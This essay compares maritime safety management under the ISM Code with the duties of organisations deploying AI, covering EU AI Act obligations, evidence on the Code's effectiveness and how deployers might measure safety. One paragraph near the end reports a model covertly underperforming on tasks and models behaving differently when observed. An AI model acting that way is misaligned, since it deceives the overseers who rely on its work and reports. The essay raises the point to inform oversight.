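# What shipping's safety management systems can teach organisations that deploy AI

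## The ISM Code and the organisations that deploy AI

The International Safety Management Code (ISM Code) is the mandatory international standard for managing ships safely and preventing pollution. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted it in 1993, and it became binding on the first classes of ship in 1998. The Code governs organisations more than equipment. It requires a shipping company to run a safety management system (SMS), which consists of the policies, procedures, roles, reports and audits the company uses to manage safety. Outside bodies must certify that the system exists and that people follow it.

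Like shipping companies, organisations that use AI must safely operate a complicated system that somebody else usually built. The law has required shipping companies to work at this for 28 years, and researchers have studied the results. However, the Code was not written for AI, and no established body of research applies it to AI. IMO's summary page, *The International Safety Management (ISM) Code*, lists no amendments that took effect after January 2015, and the most closely related provision on the page is a resolution on cyber risk. Much of the comparison is therefore inference. Studies of the Code provide evidence about ships, and only experience with deployed AI can confirm that their lessons apply to a hospital or a bank.

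### From voluntary guidance to binding law

The idea that a shipping company's office shares responsibility for safety at sea is older than the ISM Code. Bhattacharya (2012), in *The effectiveness of the ISM Code*, traces it to an investigation of tanker accidents in the early 1980s, which found poor safety management and recommended that managers support their captains better. Two industry bodies, the International Chamber of Shipping and the International Shipping Federation, then wrote a voluntary Code of Good Management Practice in Safe Ship Operation. In 1986 the British Department of Transport issued a similar guidance notice, which was also voluntary.

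Governments had reason to want more than advice. A ship's flag State, the country where it is registered, is responsible for enforcing safety law on it. From the late 1960s, owners moved ships in growing numbers to registers such as Panama, Liberia and Cyprus, whose lenient rules cut their costs. By 2005 such registers held over 80 per cent of the world fleet by size. According to Bhattacharya, this weakened the old system of control by flag State inspection, and policy makers responded with self-regulation, which required companies to manage safety themselves and show that they did. This only partly solved the problem, because flag States were still responsible for verifying the companies.

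On 6 March 1987 the British ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge after the sea rushed in through her bow doors. She was a roll-on/roll-off (ro-ro) ferry, which vehicles board through large doors in the hull. Mr Justice Sheen's report on the formal investigation, published that September, gives 188 confirmed deaths, while the British government's summary, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), gives 193.

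Britain told IMO within weeks that it had no evidence of a fundamental fault in the ship's design. Sheen found serious faults in the company's management ashore. In a passage that Bhattacharya quotes, he wrote that the directors "did not appreciate their responsibility for the safe management of their ships", and he found that they had repeatedly failed to give captains adequate support. His phrase for the management failures, "the disease of sloppiness", still appears in IMO's short official history of the Code, *Safety management and safety culture*.

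The first remedies were still technical. Sharma (2025), in *Historical Insights into Designing International Maritime Safety Management Regulation*, reconstructs the negotiations from IMO's records. Britain checked the doors of ro-ro ships leaving its ports, advised owners to fit warning lights on the bridge that show whether the doors are shut, and proposed treaty amendments on hull integrity and emergency lighting. Management came onto the agenda in November 1987, when IMO's Assembly asked for guidelines on running ro-ro passenger ferries safely, both on board and from the office. A month later Britain proposed a binding rule requiring ferry companies to name a person ashore to monitor safety and ships to carry operating manuals.

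The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to extend the British idea to all ships. But IMO's Maritime Safety Committee judged a binding chapter premature, and its working group held that companies differed too much for IMO to tell them how to organise their management. The guidelines that the Assembly adopted in October 1989 were voluntary and left out the person ashore. Britain had already put the requirement into its own law by then.

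Opinion shifted after a fire aboard another ferry, the Scandinavian Star, in 1990. Norway's official investigators recommended that the 1989 guidelines become compulsory and that flag States verify compliance. They also quoted British officials who felt that other countries had treated the lessons of the Herald as a purely British matter. When IMO revised the guidelines in October 1991, it included the person ashore. Sharma concludes that the Scandinavian Star did more than the Herald to make the regime mandatory. The order of events supports this conclusion, but the fire was not the only pressure. Nordic governments pointed out that many shipping companies were already adopting the ISO 9000 quality standards, which made the 1989 guidelines look inadequate.

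A legal objection to a binding code remained. The obvious place for one was the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on the safety of merchant ships, but in 1992 Japan and Greece argued that SOLAS deals with ships and was the wrong instrument for regulating private companies. Greece also doubted that a flag State could verify the management of a company operating in another country. The committee decided to make the Code voluntary at first, with the aim of eventually making it mandatory. The IMO Assembly adopted the *International Management Code for the Safe Operation of Ships* on 4 November 1993, and in May 1994 a treaty conference added a new chapter IX to SOLAS to make it binding.

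The ISM Code took effect in two steps, according to *International Safety Management* by the International Association of Ports and Harbors (IAPH). On 1 July 1998 it became mandatory for passenger ships and for tankers, gas carriers, bulk carriers and high-speed cargo craft of at least 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume. On 1 July 2002 it became mandatory for other cargo ships of that size, including container ships, and for mobile offshore drilling units. The first of these dates came more than eleven years after the Herald capsized, although Bhattacharya describes the Code's adoption after the disaster as speedy.

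### What the Code requires

Most provisions in the Code use the word "should", but SOLAS makes them mandatory. The duties fall mainly on the company, which the Code defines as the owner or any manager or charterer that has taken on responsibility for operating the ship.

The ISM Code, published by IMO, first requires a company to set out a policy describing how it will achieve safety and protect the environment, and to carry out that policy at every level, on board and ashore. The company must also define in writing the responsibility and authority of everyone whose work affects safety. An owner who hands over the operation of a ship must tell the flag State who now operates it. Each company must appoint a designated person ashore (DPA), who monitors the safety of its ships and has direct access to top management.

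The master, or captain, has overriding authority to make decisions about safety and pollution, and the SMS must state this clearly. The master must also review the SMS periodically and report its deficiencies to the office. The company must provide enough qualified and medically fit seafarers to operate the ship safely, familiarise people with new duties, and give the crew information about the SMS in a language they understand.

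The company must have procedures, plans and instructions for key shipboard operations, with checklists where useful, and must assign the tasks to qualified people. It must work out which emergencies could arise on board, decide how to respond to them, and hold drills.

Reporting covers accidents, hazardous situations and non-conformities. A non-conformity is an observed situation in which objective evidence shows that someone has not met a specified requirement, such as a rule of the Code or of the company's own system. An audit or a routine inspection of the ship may reveal one. The company must investigate and analyse each report, then act to prevent a recurrence. IMO has issued separate guidance on near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

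The maintenance rules require the company to inspect its ships at suitable intervals and keep records of the work. It must also identify equipment whose sudden failure could be dangerous, take steps to make that equipment reliable, and regularly test the back-ups. For documents, the company must make valid versions available wherever people need them, have authorised staff approve changes, and promptly remove out-of-date versions.

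For internal review, the company carries out safety audits on board and ashore at least every twelve months, with up to three months' grace in exceptional circumstances. The auditors must be independent of the area they audit unless the company's size or nature makes that impracticable. The last step is certification by outsiders, who issue a Document of Compliance to the company and a Safety Management Certificate to each ship. Each certificate lasts at most five years, and a ship needs both to trade.

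### Why it sets goals

Older maritime law mostly set specific requirements, such as minimum standards for construction and life-saving equipment. The Code leaves the content of the safety system largely to the company. In IMO's *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management (ISM) Code* (2024), a panel of four experts led by Michelle Grech explains that this is because operations vary too much for a single set of instructions, and a company is best placed to identify the risks of its own operations. A ferry that loads cars several times a day and a chemical tanker on a long ocean passage face different emergencies. The Code does not list these emergencies, but it requires each company to identify its own and practise for them.

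The Code uses phrases like "as appropriate" to leave room in what a procedure contains, but it sets exact times for checking procedures, through twelve-month audits and five-year certificates.

It also makes checking harder. Unlike an inspector counting lifejackets, an auditor of an SMS has to judge whether the procedures suit the ship and whether the crew follow them, and can't establish either from a tidy manual. This difficulty is one reason researchers still argue over how much safer the Code has made shipping.

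### Who checks whom

IMO writes the standard, and governments enforce it. The company first checks its own work through internal audits, and it must also verify that anyone doing delegated safety tasks does them as the Code requires.

Most flag States appoint recognized organizations to audit and certify on their behalf. These are usually classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and survey ships against them. The Document of Compliance needs verification every year, and the Safety Management Certificate needs it at least once between issue and expiry. If auditors find a major non-conformity, the flag State should withdraw the certificate. A major non-conformity is either a deviation that seriously threatens people, the ship or the environment and needs immediate correction, or a failure to implement a requirement effectively and systematically. A company that loses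 its Document of Compliance also loses the Safety Management Certificates of all the ships that depend on that document.

Port State control is the last line of defence. A country may inspect foreign ships that call at its ports, and its officers can issue deficiency notices or detain a ship. The IMO panel says such an inspection gives only a snapshot, and it is less detailed than a flag State's should be. Groups of countries coordinate inspections through regional agreements, and most groups now target ships instead of boarding them at random.

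Suppose a company in Hamburg manages a container ship registered in Liberia. The company audits itself every year. Liberia is responsible for the certificates, though a recognized organization probably sends the auditors. When the ship docks in Brisbane, Australian officers may board and ask for the papers, and they can keep the ship in port if the papers do not match what they see on deck. Four bodies have looked at the same safety system. Three of them rely on what they can learn in a short visit, so the checks depend heavily on the company's honesty and the quality of the certifying auditors.

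### Deployers and providers

In AI, the corresponding roles are provider and deployer. A provider develops an AI system or supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work, whether or not it built the system. The European Union's AI Act, which assigns duties by role, defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system "under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*).

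When a hospital buys a triage tool, software that ranks patients arriving at the emergency department by urgency, the firm that developed and sells the tool is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The nurses who consult the ranking are neither, since they act under the hospital's authority. If the hospital's own engineers had built the tool, the hospital would be both provider and deployer. According to the scope provisions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers providers that put systems on the EU market, wherever those providers are established, so a hospital in Lyon may well have a provider in California.

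The hospital's position resembles that of the company in the ISM Code. Both operate something that another firm designed, rely on their own staff to use it properly, and have to deal with what goes wrong. The comparison with shipping is based on this resemblance, which is an inference from the two sets of rules.

### What EU law asks of deployers

Article 26 of the AI Act contains the main duties, which apply only to high-risk systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness and triaging emergency patients, and certain AI embedded in regulated products.

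Under the EU AI Act, a deployer of a high-risk AI system must take technical and organisational measures to use it in line with the provider's instructions, and must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, so the Act, like the ISM Code, lets the organisation decide much of the method.

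The European Commission's official summary, *Article 26*, lists further duties. The deployer must monitor the system in operation, manage the data it feeds in and keep logs for at least six months. It must also tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work, inform people subject to AI-assisted decisions, and cooperate with the authorities. Public authorities must also register their use. If the triage tool contributed to a serious incident, the hospital would have to notify the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. VDE, the German electrotechnical association, adds that a deployer who cannot reach the provider must notify the authority directly, and that deployers must stop using a system that presents a risk.

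None of this binds deployers yet. Article 26 was due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force six days earlier, postponed it. Obligations for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and those for AI embedded in products start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The amendments reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) change Articles 25 and 27 but leave the text of Article 26 as it was.

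Some duties already apply. Article 50's transparency rules, which cover matters such as marking AI-generated content, took effect on 2 August 2026, as the law firm COBALT stresses. Article 4 requires every deployer, whatever the level of risk, to take measures that support its staff's AI literacy. Until July 2026 deployers had to ensure that literacy, but legislators softened the duty because they thought it too heavy, particularly for smaller firms. The ISM Code is stricter, requiring a company to ensure that everyone involved in its SMS adequately understands the relevant rules.

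Article 26 has rough counterparts to the Code's requirements on staffing, monitoring, record-keeping and incident reporting. Unlike the Code, it does not require deployers to hold drills, audit themselves every year or appoint a person with direct access to top management.

### The voluntary standard

ISO/IEC 42001 comes closer to a full safety management system. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023 for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. An organisation that adopts it sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities and makes sure staff are competent. It assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on individuals and society, then chooses controls and records why it left others out. The organisation audits and reviews its management system at planned intervals, and must correct the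 nonconformities it finds. An independent certification body can also audit the management system and certify it.

Much of this would look familiar in a shipping office, for a historical reason. According to Sharma, when the Nordic countries proposed stronger IMO guidelines in 1991, they adapted provisions from the quality standards ISO 9001 and ISO 9004, and their draft included internal audits and management reviews. ISO/IEC 42001 shares its basic structure with the current ISO 9001. However, a ship cannot legally trade without its two certificates, whereas a hospital may run its triage tool without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and Article 26 will not require it to get one.

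## Did the ISM Code make ships safer?

The world loses far fewer ships than it did before the ISM Code, but no evaluation has established how much of that improvement the Code caused. Accident counts can show that safety improved, but not why. Surveys and interviews can show how the Code changed people's work, but seafarers and managers cannot know what would have happened without it. On balance, the evidence suggests that the Code helps companies that take it seriously, but there is no reliable figure for the lives or ships it has saved.

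### Losses and serious casualties

Ship losses are the best evidence that shipping has become safer. IMO's 2024 panel, using figures from the insurer Allianz, writes that the world fleet lost about 200 ships a year thirty years ago and 26 in 2023, a record low. That is a fall of 87 per cent. The fleet plainly did not shrink by as much, so each ship's risk of loss also fell.

Linking the fall to the Code is harder. The count starts in about 1994, four years before the Code applied to any ship. The panel gives only the first and last figures, so it is unclear how much of the fall came before 1998. The count also includes ships of 100 gross tonnage and above, whereas the Code covers cargo ships only from 500 gross tonnage.

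Serious casualties have not fallen in the same way. The reported number, which includes machinery breakdowns, collisions, groundings and fires, rose from 2,773 in 2014 to 2,951 in 2023. According to Bhattacharya, the International Union of Marine Insurance reported in 2008 that total losses had fallen since 1998 while serious losses had more than quadrupled. One possible explanation is that ships now survive accidents that would once have sunk them. Another is that a larger share of accidents is now recorded.

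The panel also cites InterManager, the ship managers' trade association, which found no noticeable decrease between 2013 and 2023 in crew deaths and accidents from trips and falls, enclosed spaces and lifeboats.

Serious casualties rose by 6.4 per cent, from 2,773 to 2,951, but this alone doesn't show that the Code failed, because a larger fleet will have more accidents even if each ship is equally safe. The useful measure is casualties per ship. Dividing 1.064, the factor by which casualties grew, by the factor by which the fleet grew gives the change in that rate.

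| Growth of the fleet, 2014 to 2023 | Change in serious casualties per ship |
|---|---|
| None | Up 6.4 per cent |
| 6.4 per cent | No change |
| 10 per cent | Down 3.3 per cent |
| 20 per cent | Down 11.3 per cent |

The IMO panel presents the rise as support for doubts about the Code, but it gives no fleet size for either year, so its figures do not show whether an individual ship became more or less likely to have a serious casualty. Even with fleet sizes, the figures could not show whether introducing the Code worked, because it had been fully in force for twelve years by 2014 and both counts come from a fleet already subject to it.

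### Accidents before and after the Code

A better test compares accidents from before and after the Code took effect. Bhattacharya summarises one such study, of 268 accidents in Greek shipping. Human error accounted for about 64 per cent of the accidents before the Code and about 52 per cent afterwards. Among tankers and ro-ro passenger ships, the share fell further, from about 84 to 55 per cent.

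This is encouraging, because better management ought to reduce human error. However, human error's share of accidents can also fall because other kinds of accident increase. Suppose human error caused 64 accidents in each period, while accidents from other causes rose from 36 to 59. Human error's share would fall from 64 to 52 per cent, even though it caused just as many accidents as before. Bhattacharya considers the analysis rigorous but too narrow, because it ignored market conditions and other inspections, such as oil companies' inspections of tankers.

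More recent work is less favourable. Mok, D'Agostini and Ryoo (2023) compared maritime accidents in Korean waters to test whether the Code was still effective. The IMO panel lists their paper among studies that question the Code's effectiveness because companies do not apply it as intended. The panel also cites the paper for the view that the Code needs a review to stay relevant.

The panel also cites Almklov and Lamvik (2018), who argue that the Code raised standards at first and then lost some of its effect. They partly blame outsourcing and complicated ownership, which put companies beyond the reach of regulators. If they are right, a study of the years around 1998 would overstate what the Code achieves today.

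### What seafarers and managers thought

*Managing Safety at Sea* reports an international survey that Anderson ran in 2001. He distributed more than 70,000 questionnaires to seafarers, ship operators and others in the industry, and received nearly 3,000 back (about 4 per cent). Respondents generally thought that the number of incidents had probably not changed much since 1998, but more than 30 per cent of masters and seafarers saw a significant reduction, compared with a little under 20 per cent of the other respondents.

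Anderson acknowledged that people who fill in questionnaires may differ from those who do not, and that his question assumed there had been incidents to reduce. The first responses were far more hostile than he expected and the later ones much more favourable, so he would have reported a more negative result had he closed the survey early. He still thought the answers accurately reflected the range of opinion, and he concluded that the Code was working well in a number of companies.

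IMO made its own attempt soon afterwards. Its *Assessment of the impact and effectiveness of implementation of the ISM Code* (2005) reports the work of a group of independent experts that included Anderson. The group first examined port inspection records and insurers' figures on cargo and pollution claims, and asked the classification societies what data they held. It could not separate the Code's effect from that of other new rules using any of these sources, so it used questionnaires instead.

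The IMO report covers responses from 2,959 seafarers, 89 shore staff, 39 companies and 32 flag States. Bhattacharya writes that 96 to 99 per cent of 3,109 respondents called the Code useful, but the IMO report supports those percentages only for people ashore. About 97 per cent of flag States and 95 per cent of companies rated the Code useful or very useful, and 99 per cent of shore staff said the same of their own company's SMS. The seafarers, who were the great majority of respondents, answered a different question. 74 per cent of them said the Code had made their ship a lot safer, and 21 per cent said a little safer.

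The experts did not trust such a favourable result because it did not match their own experience of the Code. They believed that people who had benefited from the Code were most likely to reply. Only 32 of the 162 flag States they approached replied. Shipping companies had handed out and collected some of the seafarers' forms in batches, and the experts threw out 257 forms that were spoiled or showed signs that answers had been copied or directed. They also warned that using an English questionnaire may have limited who could answer.

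The group kept the results as evidence about the Code's supporters, although Bhattacharya writes that it rejected them. It concluded that companies which embrace the Code see real benefits, and it recommended sending researchers into the field to hear from everyone else. Bhattacharya later did such fieldwork.

The companies reported spending an average of about $8,500 to $9,000 per ship to introduce the Code, and a further $4,000 to $4,500 per ship each year to maintain it. Almost a quarter had noticed no major benefit. These companies had chosen to reply, so the share in the whole industry may well have been higher.

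### The Australian review and the 2024 IMO study

Research on other industries offers limited help. In 2011 the Australian Transport Safety Bureau published *A systematic review of the effectiveness of safety management systems*, in which Thomas examined published research from several industries, including shipping. According to the IMO panel, the review found that an SMS is only as effective as the effort that goes into it across the whole organisation. The panel counts the review among the studies that were inconclusive about the ISM Code's specific benefits, but also cites it to support the point that an SMS seems to improve safety when a company makes it part of normal business.

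The panel's study is the broadest evaluation of the Code. IMO's Secretariat commissioned it, but the conclusions are the panel's own. The four experts reviewed 52 articles and IMO documents and combined five other kinds of evidence, each with a different weakness.

| Evidence | What the panel used | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 30 people from flag States, companies, port State control, seafarers' organisations and other bodies, in April and May 2024 | 21 of the 51 people invited did not take part |
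| Seafarers' written answers | 273 replies to an open question in an online survey of 1,501 seafarers | The question asked what needed improving, and almost all who answered it were officers |
| Accident reports | 65 official investigations of accidents since 2010 | The panel searched for reports that mentioned the Code or an SMS |
| Audit data | Findings from 2019 to 2023, supplied by six recognized organizations and one flag State | The suppliers kept their records in different ways |
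| Port inspection data | Inspections from 2013 to 2023 under the Tokyo agreement, which covers the Asia-Pacific region | One region only |

The panel found that the SMS had contributed to 53 of the 65 accidents, or 82 per cent, but it had chosen reports that mentioned safety management, so the figure is weak evidence about accidents in general. The seafarers' answers are mostly complaints because the survey asked for complaints, though nine respondents praised the Code.

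The panel checked each source against the others, so it could be fairly confident that the problems it found were real. The study was much less suited to measuring how many accidents the Code had prevented, because it included no comparable ships operating without the Code.

Most of the groups interviewed said the Code had raised safety standards and given companies a better understanding of safety culture. Many liked that it lets companies write their own procedures. Most also valued that it makes the company responsible for safety, and one company's representative recalled that before the Code the office took little responsibility for what happened on board. Some groups mentioned better communication between ship and shore.

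The panel credits the Code with helping to make shipping safer and notes that some companies now go beyond its requirements. Its main concern is that companies do not always put the Code into practice and governments do not always enforce it. Its conclusions are a sensible reading of what the participants said, but they rely on the participants' judgement that the Code was responsible for the improvements they had seen.

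The panel made six recommendations. IMO has begun work on the first, which was to revise its guidelines on implementing the Code. The responsible sub-committee started the revision at its July 2026 meeting, according to *IMO III 12* (2026), an account by the classification society DNV. The sub-committee set up a group to work on the guidelines between meetings and report to its next session, the thirteenth. It plans to have draft amendments ready for the fourteenth, which should fall in 2028 if it keeps meeting once a year. IMO's senior bodies must then approve them.

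At the same meeting, the sub-committee reviewed 59 accident investigations, and poor implementation of the SMS was again among the recurring problems. It will also consider which lessons to include in the guidelines from the accident involving the Dali, the container ship that brought down a bridge in Baltimore in 2024. The revision concerns guidance for companies and flag States and does not change the text of the Code.

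### Why it is hard to prove that the Code was the cause

Ships became safer for reasons unrelated to the Code. When IMO's 2005 group asked companies what else had made them safer, 26 of the 35 that answered named better technology. A ship with modern navigation equipment may avoid running aground regardless of what its manuals contain.

Many companies had also started managing safety before the law required it. In the same survey, 36 per cent said they had an SMS before the Code, and another 41 per cent said they had something like one. A study that compares such companies before and after 1998 may therefore find little change, even if safety management works well.

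Tanker companies may also have improved because oil companies inspect, or vet, the ships they hire and can refuse them. Anderson describes how the tanker Torepo went through at least fifty vetting inspections in the three years before she ran aground in 1997, far more outside scrutiny than ISM certification involves. The IMO panel adds that the oil industry drew up its own standard for tanker managers partly because it lacked confidence in ISM certification. The possible influence of these customers weakens the Greek study in particular, because tankers were in the group with the largest fall in human error.

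Reported accidents also depend on people's willingness to report them. The IMO group collected figures from 31 companies. Their ships reported an average of 1.44 accidents each in the year before the companies introduced the Code, 5.15 in the fourth year afterwards and 3.52 in the sixth. Reported near misses rose from 0.24 to 3.25 per ship. Yet 81 per cent of the shore staff surveyed believed that accidents and incidents had fallen.

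Both could be true if crews had begun, as the Code requires, to report accidents they used to keep quiet about. The averages may also cover different companies, since those that started late had no sixth year to report. Either way, a company whose crews report honestly can look more dangerous than one whose crews are afraid to.

Supporters of the Code have sometimes relied on a single good result. One of the thirteen mutual insurers in the International Group of P&I Clubs, which cover shipowners' liabilities, announced that its claims had fallen after 1998 and credited the Code, and IMO publicised the finding. Anderson points out that this insurer covered less than 2 per cent of world shipping, and that none of the other twelve said anything similar. With thirteen insurers, one could easily see its claims fall for a few years by chance.

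The Code's timetable offered a fairer test. Between July 1998 and July 2002, the Code applied to tankers and bulk carriers but not to container ships. Researchers could have compared accident trends in the two groups over those four years, when new technology and the state of the economy affected both. The comparison would have been imperfect, because some container lines adopted the Code early and oil companies vetted only tankers, but it would have been more informative than asking people whether safety had improved. The IMO group asked flag States about each date, and 18 of the 30 that answered said casualties had fallen since 1998, but the group did not compare ships already under the Code with those not yet covered.

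Comparing companies at a single point in time gives weaker evidence. Pantouvakis and Karakasnaki (2016), whose work the IMO panel cites, studied 163 shipping companies in Greece and found that those with an ISO 9001 quality certificate performed better under the Code. But companies choose whether to seek that certificate, and well-run ones may be more likely to do so.

### What a deployer should measure

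An organisation can avoid most of these problems if it plans its measurements before it introduces an AI system. The advice that follows is an inference from what the shipping studies lacked, and no study of the Code tested it.

The deployer first needs a baseline, a record of how often things went wrong before the AI system arrived. Suppose a hospital group with four emergency departments plans to buy a triage tool. For several months before the launch, senior clinicians could review a random sample of cases and count the urgent patients whom staff had ranked too low. They should use the same definition and kind of sample after the launch. Voluntary incident reports are a poor substitute, since staff may file more of them just because the hospital has started asking.

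It also needs a count of how often the tool is used. Ten errors in a month is an error rate of 2% if the tool ranked 500 patients, but 0.2% if it ranked 5,000. The hospital can get this number from the tool's logs if it arranges to do so in advance.

Finally, the hospital group needs something to compare the results with. It could introduce the tool in two departments in January and in the other two in July, choosing at random which go first. Suppose staff in all four departments had been ranking 40 in every 1,000 urgent patients too low, and by June the figure is 30 in the departments with the tool and 36 in those without it. The figure fell by 4 even without the tool, perhaps because of new staff or a quieter season. Subtracting that from the fall of 10 in the departments with the tool gives a better estimate of its effect, 6 fewer errors per 1,000 urgent patients. The hospital group can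 check this estimate when the other two departments start using the tool in July.

With only four departments, chance could still produce a difference of this size, so the hospital should treat the estimate as provisional. A hospital with one department could alternate weeks with and without the tool. Neither hospital should launch the tool and new safety procedures on the same day, because it couldn't then tell which one made the difference.

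## Deciding whether a ship's safety system suits deployed AI

A deployer can copy most of the duties in the ISM Code, such as writing down who is responsible for what and investigating whatever goes wrong, but it will need different ways to check that people carry them out. The Code's checks suit a machine that changes little for years and whose accidents are hard to miss, and few AI systems fit that description.

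### What ships and deployed AI have in common

The managers of a shipping company are responsible for ships that they may not see for months. A hospital's directors are in a similar position when nurses use an AI triage tool overnight. In both cases the people in charge learn about problems mainly from staff. The Code deals with this distance through a designated person ashore and reports from the ship, and a deployer can adopt both with little change.

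Shipping companies and organisations that deploy AI also face similar commercial pressure. A ship earns money by sailing on time, and a hospital that has paid for a tool to shorten its queues wants staff to use it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of what past disasters can teach people who build and use AI, describes how business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem had performed well in a military tanker aircraft. But the airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody explained to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. A hospital could make the same mistake by accepting a provider's results from another hospital as proof that a tool is safe in its own.

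In both settings, the staff closest to the work know most about it. A nurse who overrules the triage tool five times a shift has learned something that neither the hospital's managers nor the provider knows. The Code uses this kind of knowledge by requiring the master to review the SMS and report its deficiencies. A deployer could give a senior nurse the same duty.

The ISM Code and Article 26 of the EU's AI Act both let organisations largely decide how to comply. A hospital using AI can therefore fit its procedures to its own wards, but it can also write procedures that are easy to satisfy and do little for safety. Shipping companies have had the same freedom since 1998, so deployers can learn from their experience.

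### Where they differ

Providers may replace a model within months, whereas a ship's hull and engines can stay in service for decades. Suppose a provider replaces the model behind a triage tool every four months. An annual audit would then cover three models, two of them no longer in use, and a five-year certificate would cover fifteen. Such frequent replacement makes the Code's fixed timetable of audits and certificates less effective for AI, and makes control over changes more important. The Code requires authorised staff to approve changes to documents, and a deployer needs similar control over changes to the model, which the provider may make without asking.

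A fault in a model is also present in every copy of it. Suppose an officer on each of four ships has a one in 100 chance of misreading a certain warning on any given day. If the officers' mistakes are independent, all four will misread it on the same day only once in 100 million days. Now suppose four emergency departments share one triage model, which has a one in 100 chance of receiving a bad update each day. All four will have the fault on the same day once in 100 days. Kroll and colleagues describe a real case in which a badly formatted update to popular security software stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets.

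Sister ships can share design faults too, but their crews make separate decisions. Shared faults make the Code's requirement for tested back-ups less useful, because a second copy of the same model has the same faults and can't serve as a back-up. They also make fast reporting more important, since a warning from one department can protect the other three.

Everyone on board notices when a ship runs aground, but some AI failures leave no visible trace. Kroll and colleagues describe an American model that selected high-risk patients for extra care and used past costs to measure how ill each patient was. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had been concerned about bias and still missed the problem.

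Staff can't report failures they can't see, so the Code's reporting rules will catch fewer problems in AI than at sea. Ferry crews had a smaller version of this problem before warning lights showed them whether the bow doors were open. An organisation that deploys AI can rarely find failures by monitoring a single point, so it has to review samples of ordinary cases and compare results between groups of people. This makes record-keeping more important than it is on most ships.

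AI often harms people outside the organisation that uses it. Seafarers have a personal reason to take drills and defects seriously because they share the ship's danger, although an oil spill mostly hurts people ashore. A nurse is not harmed when a triage tool ranks a patient too low, nor is a bank clerk when software wrongly refuses a loan. A deployer therefore can't rely as heavily on staff reports as a shipping company can, and it needs a way for patients or customers to complain and have their complaints investigated. The Code's reporting rules do not provide for this, because they deal with reports from the ship to the company. Many AI developers have not filled this gap. Kroll and colleagues cite research on the American AI industry which found that companies consulting outsiders usually did so late, mainly sought commercially useful views, and rarely included affected people who did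 not use the product.

AI has no equivalent of port State control, which can stop an unsafe ship even if the company's auditors and the ship's flag State have been lax. Authorities can investigate some AI systems, and outside evaluators examine some developers' models, but deployers face no regular inspection of this kind. A deployer's internal audits therefore matter more than a shipping company's, because fewer people will catch problems that the auditors miss.

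A model may also behave differently when observed, or do worse work than it could without disclosing it. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, reported that one of its models had covertly underperformed on some tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. Ships' crews also tidy up for inspections, but inspectors expect this and can check for what the tidying hides. Deployers of advanced models can therefore rely less on drills and on audits that depend on watching a demonstration, and checks on the results of ordinary work matter more. The concern is much smaller for a simple model that only turns a patient's readings into a score.

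### Borrowing safety management for health care

In 2023, England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) examined whether health care should adopt safety management systems from other industries. For its report, *Safety management systems*, it interviewed 17 people from those industries (two from shipping), 15 from health care and three academics.

Regulators in aviation, rail, shipping and the other industries HSSIB examined require an organisation to have an SMS before it may operate. The investigators divided an SMS into four areas: safety policy, managing risks, checking performance, and promoting safety through training and communication. English health care organisations carry out many of these activities, but no rule requires them to have all four. Interviewees called safety work in health care reactive and fragmented.

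Responsibility was a particular weakness. Several health care organisations told the investigators that safety was everybody's job, but no framework set out who should manage risks that cross between organisations. An earlier investigation had heard that nobody managed patients' safety at the boundary between health care and social care. A triage tool could easily create a similar gap, because the provider, the hospital's IT staff and the emergency department each control part of the risk.

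Several interviewees warned against copying another industry's system directly. An academic said that organisations can copy a system's visible structure without the culture and ways of thinking that make it work. A safety leader from the nuclear industry, whose methods are slow and highly controlled, feared that importing a system could widen the gap between how managers imagine the work and how staff do it. A rail safety director recalled that executives had rushed a change to a management system and taken the wrong approach, and that it took six months to improve matters.

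HSSIB recommended that NHS England explore safety management systems (SMSs) and support them if appropriate. This caution was justified, because HSSIB's study could show that health care had gaps but not that an SMS would close them. The investigators did not measure whether anyone became safer, and people who run an SMS may be inclined to favour it. HSSIB's table of interviewees also lists all 15 health care participants under national bodies, not hospitals, so the study is weak evidence of how an SMS would work on a ward, where staff would have to fit it around their patients.

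### Uber's self-driving tests

On 18 March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system failed to recognise her, and the safety driver, whose job was to take over when necessary, did not prevent the collision. Prosecutors later charged the driver with negligent homicide.

Uber had blamed its operators before. Macrae (2021), in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, cites a December 2016 press report that the company blamed humans for traffic offences by its self-driving cars in San Francisco, where California ordered a halt. Macrae uses the case to argue that blaming individual operators for the failure of a complex system does little to prevent further failures.

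Kroll and colleagues explain that the driver was a weak safeguard because people who are not actively controlling a machine grow complacent and lose track of what is happening around them. Researchers had known this since at least 1983. Blaming the driver also takes attention away from the people who designed the arrangement. A hospital would repeat the error if it told nurses to catch the triage tool's mistakes without giving them the time or information to do so.

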